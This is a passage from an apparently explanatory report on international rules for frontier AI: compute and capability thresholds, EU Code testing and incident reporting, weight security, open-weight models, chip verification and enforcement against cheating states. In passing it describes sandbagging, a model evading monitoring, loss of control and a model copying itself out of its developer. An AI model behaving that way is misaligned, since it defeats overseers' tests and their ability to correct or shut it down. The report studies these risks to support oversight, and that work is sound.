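In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. Even so, a 10²⁶ threshold would miss many models that a safety standard ought to cover.

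Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute") reports his remarks. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. This makes his argument more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that would burden them more than their competitors.

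Lowering the threshold only helps for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year and about 7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. The threshold would also still cover older, inefficiently trained models that pose little danger.

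Most laboratories keep their training compute confidential for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator that relied on public estimates could misjudge which models its rules covered.

### Could regulators measure learning instead of computing?

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an alternative in which laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

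Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. But it doesn't capture what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems or completing tasks.

Kaplan published figures that show how large this gap can be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison is rough because the companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not test every model in the same way.

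Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone might also lead developers to use more intensive reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine measurements of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it does.

### What capability thresholds would solve

Capability thresholds would catch the efficient models that a compute threshold misses, and would spare large but harmless ones needless restrictions.

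The hard part is expressing a danger as a number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one way to do this for biological weapons. Novices try to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI model's help and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their chances of success.

Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The model would fall under a rule for models that at least double the success rate, but not under one that requires half of all novices to succeed. With groups of this size, the model's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 percentage points. Larger trials would narrow the range, but they cost more and take longer, and the developer may be waiting to release the model.

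Thresholds for general ability are even harder to set. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Ten more points on a benchmark might be a small gain at one end of the scale and a large one at the other. A threshold for a specific danger, such as "can take over a company's network unaided", avoids some of this problem because its meaning doesn't depend on a test score.

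Companies that sign the EU Code have to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, including during development, so that they don't discover a danger only after the model is finished. They also estimate when a model of theirs will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far.

Under the Code, signatories divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They have to justify the tiers and leave a safety margin, partly because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. Each company still chooses its own tiers, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024, but a regulator can now read the justification and challenge it.

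An international standard could sensibly use both compute and capability thresholds. A low compute threshold would determine which developers must run the tests, and capability thresholds would determine how they must respond to the results. Governments would then need to agree on only a few dangerous capabilities, and the compute threshold could stay crude without doing much harm.

### What developers would test before release

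Every signatory of the Code has to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

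Harmful manipulation is the one other governments would be most likely to dispute, because they disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The first three appear in many of the 2026 proposals.

Before release, a signatory company works out how each risk could arise, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. This rule also covers models used only internally, which many of the 2026 proposals neglect.

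The Code requires testers to bring out at least as much of a model's ability as a relevant attacker could, for instance by giving it extra tools, more computing time or further training. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, when a model performs badly on purpose because it detects a test. Without these rules, a developer could ask a model a few blunt questions, record the refusals and report that it was safe.

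Companies can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not raise the risk, and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. This exemption saves effort on small updates, but its value depends on how well the benchmarks measure risk.

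A signatory then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, with the test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The examples let officials see whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from something like a software bug.

The Code requires companies to test a model before release but not to wait for permission to release it. The report is due by the day of release, and the AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it sends a shorter version first. The model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before officials see the full results.

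In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which gives advice on a less technical part of the Code. It explains how companies should divide the four jobs of overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the whole system works. One way to comply is to assign monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products, and so has less reason to play down a problem that would delay a launch.

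### What external evaluators would see

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is similar to an earlier safe model or they cannot find anyone qualified. To use the second exception, a company must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty of having no external evaluation. This exception could become important if many developers need the same few experts at once.

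The leaders' call of September 2026 left open what "sufficient access" for evaluators would mean. The Code is much more specific:

- Evaluators get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate.
- They may also see the model's written reasoning and some of its internal workings.
- They get enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.
- The company may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, so it cannot use them to train the model to pass.

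After release, more evaluators should get free access for research. A company must not retaliate against those who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It can normally delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing would make the danger worse.

Evaluators must also be free of "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The Code is unclear about whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one company's fees would qualify. A common standard could settle this by having developers pay into a shared fund that assigns the evaluators.

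Even when outside assessors have good access, the public may not see the evidence. In November 2026, the research organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an unusually detailed outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

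Anthropic's reason is fair, and publishing such secrets could even speed up the race that worried the evaluators. But without them, readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator could receive the complete version in confidence, as the EU's AI Office does with companies' own reports, and an international standard could extend this access to a small group of governments.

Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed could also notice problems between formal tests, while a company is training a model or using it to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company's embedded evaluators should have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

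### Why testers can disagree about the same model

The international network of national AI institutes has begun writing guidance to make test results comparable, but small choices in testing can change those results greatly.

If a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt, an institute that allows one attempt would usually record a failure. An institute that allows ten independent attempts would see at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both would have measured correctly, but the first might report that the model was below a threshold and the second that it was above.

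Testers may also give the model different tools, set different limits on computing time or use versions with different safeguards. One team may count a refusal as a lack of ability, while another rewrites the question until the model answers. Translating a test can make it easier or harder, so a score in English may not match one in Korean.

The Code requires tests to be reproducible, so that another researcher with the same data, code and computing conditions gets consistent results. A shared standard would also need to set the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rules for any test that could stop a release. Testers should still be free to explore beyond these tests.

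### Which incidents developers would report, and how fast

The EU Code sets deadlines according to the type of harm. They apply when a model directly or indirectly led to the harm, or when the developer has good reason to suspect that it did.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
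| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline is longer for a death than for a data breach, probably because a breach can spread while officials wait, whereas it often takes time to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

A company's first report on an incident covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

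Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, a starting point that Britain's Manchester Compact leaves open. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after linking it to its tests, within the five days that the Code allows.

Speed was therefore not the main problem in that case. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, Yicai reported. A public post may leave out details that officials need.

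As an international standard, the Code's biggest gap is that signatories report only to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It does not require them to warn a hospital in Brazil or a government in Japan. Five days is also a long time if AI agents are still spreading through computer networks. A better rule might require a short warning within hours to anyone in immediate danger, and a fuller report later.

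The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, meaning dangerous failures that happened to cause no harm, although signatories should take them into account when they reassess a model. A shared standard would benefit from collecting near misses too, because developers can often learn from them without anyone being harmed.

### How developers would protect model weights

The best-known scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level should stop a stronger attacker than the one before:

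1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for an easy target.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
4. Routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers.
5. Top-priority operations by those same states.

The last two levels differ in how badly a state wants the weights. Level 4 covers a spy agency that tries several companies and moves on, while level 5 covers one that spends years on a single laboratory, recruiting its staff and tampering with its equipment.

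The EU Code's minimum is close to level 3. Signatories must protect against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They must also consider other attackers they expect, which could include states, but the Code does not require every frontier model to withstand a foreign intelligence service. That is a serious weakness if governments are right that frontier models matter for national security.

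Some of the Code's controls are ordinary office security, such as strong passwords and software updates. Others are specific to AI, and companies have to keep a register of every copy of a model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and review at least every six months who and what can access them. The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats, so companies have to isolate a model from the systems it could use to copy itself outside the company.

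Outsiders know little about how well laboratories meet these levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the laboratories' current levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate. The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office which attackers they aim to stop and how their controls do so. The public may see only a summary. This is reasonable because the details would help thieves, but a company could state its level without revealing how it achieved it.

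Engineers are still working out what the highest level, level 5, requires in practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first revision of a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand a top-priority attack by the world's most capable hackers. A treaty could therefore require level 3 now, rather than level 5, and set a date for reaching higher levels as models become more dangerous.

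Protecting weights alone may also become less useful. If better algorithms explain much of the recent progress, as Kaplan argues, a thief could benefit almost as much from learning how a company trains its models as from stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes five matching levels. Ideas are harder to guard than a file of weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation or a visitor can see it on a screen.

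### What to do about open-weight models

Most of these rules assume that a developer can fix or withdraw a model after release. Developers of open-weight models lose that ability once people download the weights.

Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer. But this privacy also makes misuse harder to monitor, according to the NTIA, a US government agency. The agency also noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests somewhat more effective. A government could ask cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model, but a criminal group or a state with its own hardware could keep using it.

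The EU Code does not ban open weights. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and that withstand attempts to remove them, including further training by an attacker. They could first offer access only through their own servers, then publish the weights after seeing how people use the model. The Code's duty to "withdraw, or recall" a model that becomes too risky would have little effect once its weights are public.

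An open-weight developer therefore needs a larger safety margin. A model that can't quite help a novice build a weapon today might be able to next year, when people have better tools to use with it. The developer of a closed model could then restrict access, but the developer of an open one should assume before publishing that somebody will remove every safeguard and improve the model.

Under the Code, a company no longer has to protect a closed model's weights once anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free. But if open models stay four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute found for hacking, the duty could lapse within about half a year of a closed model's release. And since no single scale measures capability, a company could argue that its model was inferior overall even if it was better at something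 dangerous, such as designing viruses.

The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, but the Commission would have little power over a company that posted its model's weights online and earned nothing in Europe. Britain's AI minister raised the same problem when he argued that international rules should come before a British law. A common minimum standard would solve this problem only if every country with capable developers enforced it.

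## How could an international body check that the rules are kept?

An international body could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and interview the staff. Proving what the chips have computed is still largely a research problem, and a secret site with a few thousand chips might go unnoticed. If inspectors caught the United States or China breaking a rule, no existing institution could reliably make either country stop.

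### Five institutions as models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an inspection body. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records and take samples that can show traces of undeclared work. More than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals help them notice tampering between visits, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

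*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovering secret enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s, though an exiled Iranian opposition group had pointed to the Iranian facilities first. The agency relies on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members to admit inspectors, and on its right to report violators to the UN Security Council. But it cannot make a country stay in the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

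AI differs from nuclear material in what inspectors can count. Stealing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. AI chips are more like uranium because they are physical, expensive and made in very few factories. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, while chips do not.

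The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research and does not carry out inspections. Its only leverage is that governments approve its main summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. There is much less research on the risks of frontier AI, and companies hold much of the evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI already does work similar to the IPCC's, so a second IPCC would add little to verification.

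The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments rather than airlines, and leaves enforcement to other countries. In May 2021, the US regulator decided that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until September 2023. An AI body could likewise audit national regulators, which would take far fewer people than testing every model. But countries would find it harder to block a foreign model than an aircraft, which has to land where officials can stop it, because people can use the model over the internet or download it.

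The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, relies on banks to put pressure on countries that do badly in its peer reviews. Such a country can be put on a public "grey list", as South Africa was from February 2023 to October 2025, and banks elsewhere then treat its transactions as riskier. In AI, cloud companies could play a similar role by checking who rents large numbers of chips. Ansari warns that a customer could split a training run among several companies, as criminals split deposits to stay below reporting limits. Many of the largest developers also own data centres, so they would be checking themselves.

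Peer pressure also works less well on powerful countries. In 2016, the FATF found the United States non-compliant with the standard on identifying companies' real owners, but it never put the country on its grey list.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has no rules to enforce. Its members have shared the cost of particle accelerators since 1954, and they stay because few could afford such machines alone. An AI version could research safety and develop tools for inspectors. However, companies own the best AI models, and Ho and colleagues think such a laboratory could struggle to get enough access to them. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. CERN publishes its results, but a laboratory studying how AI could help make weapons could not always do so.

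### Designs for an AI body

Ho and colleagues adapted these precedents into four possible institutions:

- A **commission** would assess the science, like the IPCC.
- A **governance organisation** would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, like ICAO, the FATF or the IAEA.
- A **collaborative** would buy or build advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, somewhat as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines.
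- A **safety project** would give researchers shared computers and access to models, like CERN.

Countries might also accept inspections in return for access to the collaborative's models. But sharing those models would risk spreading the dangerous abilities that the inspections were meant to control.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check, for example, whether Canada's regulators held Canadian developers to the international standard. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose production involved AI from an uncertified country.

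Under this design, a country that stayed out would lose export markets, and foreign inspectors would probably see fewer company secrets because they would mainly examine regulators. Customs officers would have a harder job because they cannot tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. A ban on goods from a country as large as China would also hurt the countries that imposed it. The proposal does not cover military AI.

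Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further. MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The main terms of their draft treaty are:

- The United States and China form an executive council, which can act only if both agree.
- Countries ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
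- Within 120 days, countries bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
- Countries restrict research that would make general AI more capable.

The treaty's training limit is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strictest rules, so it would stop companies from training new models anywhere near today's frontier. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

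The council's voting rule is a weakness even for people who share MIRI's aims, because a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspicious site) would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a visit to its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its intelligence services to do its own verification.

A strong right to inspect is of little use if governments are reluctant to accuse one another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it, yet no country asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

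In 2026, Ansari proposed building a system in stages, starting with national rules, then adding checks between pairs of countries such as the United States and China, and finally a treaty. He estimates that the tools for the treaty stage are at least six to eight years away, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) borrows the IAEA's distinction between routine inspections, which follow a schedule, and special inspections, which the agency can start when it lacks the information it needs. A country or company that kept breaking the rules would lose its certification. The paper also cites Robinson's proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and set up by 2028.

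### Counting sites and chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declarations of how AI chips are used are accurate and that those uses follow the rules. They also have to confirm that nobody is using chips without declaring them. The paper's methods are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller projects could escape notice.

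The first step is a register of data centres and the chips in them. Under the MIRI draft, countries would report the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of their chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could then compare the register with factory records and what they find on site.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, but it looked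 only for large sites.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted computer send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres of cable away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive. On-site inspection is established but invasive, and video tours led by an auditor fall in between. The paper suggests using export controls to try out such methods before a wider AI agreement depends on them.

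### How often would inspectors find a breach?

Suppose countries have declared 200 data centres, two of the centres are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance of missing both is (180/200) × (179/199), or about 81%, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 19%. If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time when they visit such a centre, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 10%.

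If two of the 200 sites were in breach, inspectors would have to visit 137 sites for a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the two. If the same two sites stayed in breach and inspectors drew a new random sample of 20 from all 200 each year, the chance would reach only 65% after five years.

Targeted inspections can do much better. Suppose electricity records, chip transfers and tips from staff produce a list of 40 suspicious sites. The table shows the chance that 20 visits include at least one site in breach.

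| How inspectors choose the 20 sites | Both breaches are on the list | Neither breach is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 200 | 19% | 19% |
| 20 from the list | 76% | 0% |
| 15 from the list and 5 from the other 160 | 62% | 6% |

A good list makes 20 visits four times as effective, but the visits are useless if the list is bad. A government that knows which signs inspectors look for could also keep a site off the list. Some random visits are therefore worthwhile, because they leave no declared site entirely safe from inspection.

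None of these methods finds an undeclared site. Inspectors could visit all 200 registered data centres and learn nothing about an unregistered 201st.

### Checking what the chips did

A hall full of AI chips looks much the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore need records of the work, and a way to test whether the records are true. One approach that Baker and colleagues examine would work roughly like this:

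1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data.
2. Inspectors pick a few intervals and repeat that part of the training on computers they trust.
3. If the result closely matches the next saved copy, the record is probably honest.
4. Inspectors add up the computing in all the records and compare it with the total that the site's chips did, which they estimate from measurements such as power use.

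Researchers have not solved all the technical problems. A developer might design data that fools the spot checks, and small errors in the last step could hide a large amount of computing. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the missing 5% would equal the work of 5,000 chips. Running at half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 47 days.

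Chips could in principle keep the records themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. It has reached 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

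Rules on how people use finished models would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to monitor every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights at a few very secure sites, so inspectors have fewer places to watch. If inspectors checked only training runs, they would also miss much of the work that finished models now do to build new ones.

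### Can inspectors test a model without learning its secrets?

Many proposed rules depend on what a model can do, so inspectors would also have to run tests at the developer's site. They would need to know that the model they tested was the one the company actually used. The company would want to be sure that the inspectors could not take the weights, which might be worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

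Governments have the same worry about military secrets. Ho and colleagues expect some states to fear that international inspections would help their adversaries. Keeping inspectors away from a model's weights would not be enough, because they could still remember the training methods.

Inspectors could test a company's model using Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips. The company supplies the encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted questions, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break current versions.

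The two sides could instead guard a small group of computers together. The model and the test questions would go in, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. This would protect the model's weights well, but inspectors who saw only "pass" could miss something odd they hadn't thought to test for.

The MIRI draft relies more on rules for people. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices from a training site. The inspected country has to approve the members of a challenge inspection team. More sensitive sites can have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These protections would make inspections easier to accept, but a government with something to hide could use them to keep out the best experts.

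Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting sites from outside. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could wait at the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. They could not enter the factories. Similarly, inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. They would learn few secrets, but could not tell whether a model had passed its safety tests.

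### Finding hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals give more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s because of its cooling equipment, but the smaller a site is, the more ordinary it looks. The training times in the table assume that the chips run at half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

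| H100s at the site | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to do 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size | 23 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those at hospitals and hotels | Nearly 8 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Possibly just a 12-metre container | More than 6 years |

A site that satellites might well miss could therefore train a model above the EU's threshold in less than a year. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continues, in two years the site with 1,000 chips would need only 26 days to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today.

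These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put a data centre underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips may be impossible to trace to an owner, and that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

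The best remedy is probably to stop new chips from reaching hidden sites. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those made before the agreement began. Tracking works best while a few companies control production, which may not last because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal activity that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues think states could use whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence sooner than other methods, because these need little new technology. A programme for employees could offer regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and financial rewards. To limit leaks, inspectors would ask only agreed questions, such as whether the company had declared all its training runs.

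Secrets are hard to keep in a large group. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 95% if 300 people know and about 18% if 20 people know.

OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would risk a leak. But as AI does more of the research, a violator may need far fewer people. A government could also choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, though they would first have to get out of the country.

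*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with a ban on frontier AI research. Few people can currently advance the frontier, and they need computing power to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor both the researchers and the computing power. The paper predicts that AI will automate research activities, which would make monitoring the researchers less informative.

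National intelligence agencies can check on another country without its permission, but their findings can be hard to use in public. An agency may refuse to show its evidence because that would expose a source, and other countries may then suspect that it invented the charge. An international body could use secret tips to choose sites to inspect and publish only what its own inspectors found there.

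### What could anyone do about a major power that cheated?

Iran's case shows how slow enforcement can be, even against a country much weaker than the United States or China. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December. By contrast, a government that threw inspectors out of a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in just over three weeks. The Council could not sanction the United States or China, since both have a veto.

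**Reciprocity** is the simplest alternative. If either China or the United States breaks a limit, the other stops observing it too. This requires no court or vote, and it could deter a country that prefers an agreement to a race. But retaliating also restarts the race. After Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, Washington began withholding data that the treaty required, which left both sides knowing less about each other's weapons.

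**Trade and technology restrictions** would let countries put pressure on a violator without abandoning the rules themselves. They could refuse to sell the violator chips, rent it computing power or buy its AI. China would be hard to isolate because it makes some of its own chips. Ansari also cites research suggesting that very strict export controls can speed up the growth of a rival's own industry. The United States would be even harder to isolate because other countries depend on its chip designers and cloud companies.

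**Remote switches** could make chips stop working if their owner broke the rules or refused inspection. This would be much faster than sanctions, but few governments would accept a switch that the US government controlled. One proposal is to require several governments to approve each use. Nobody has built such a system, and a hacker who found a flaw in it might be able to shut down hospitals' computers.

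**Force** is the last resort in the MIRI draft. If sanctions and other pressure failed, or there was no time for them, members could sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. They would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force would deter cheating and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

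Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a country that had promised not to retaliate might do so anyway once it was attacked. The draft's executive council would review an attack, but possibly only afterwards, so a false accusation could do enormous damage before anyone corrected it.

Most disputes would probably begin with something less clear, such as a missing shipment of chips or a power reading that didn't match the records. For these cases, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating, demanding closer monitoring, ordering a temporary pause and finally imposing partial penalties. A pause of a few weeks would cost an innocent developer money, but it would also stop one that had broken the rules from finishing its model while governments argued about the evidence.

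## Were earlier commitments kept, and how do the 2026 proposals differ?

Companies only partly kept their earlier promises. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments published a safety framework, and four of those have since weakened their promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Governments did better, mostly because they promised less. The 2026 proposals are more demanding than the earlier texts, above all on outside checks, but the United States supports less of this joint work than it did in 2023.

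### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Only four companies had one in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The original 16 signatories later became 20, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from the time when xAI's framework was still a draft, sorts them as follows:

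- **Twelve published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Two published something narrower:** IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices.
- **Six published nothing:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

About 12 companies met the deadline or came close to it, but publishing a document was only part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' pledges, found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise.

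The number of signatories with a proper framework then stopped rising. In November 2025, eight of the 20 still had none, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The most recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories, on information gathered up to 3 June 2026. Two of the seven, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still published no framework almost 16 months after the deadline. The index doesn't cover the other 13 signatories, so the total for 2026 is uncertain.

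Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to send a framework to the AI Office, so it may have one that the public cannot see. Z.ai's chief executive signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but his company had not yet published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

### What the frameworks lack

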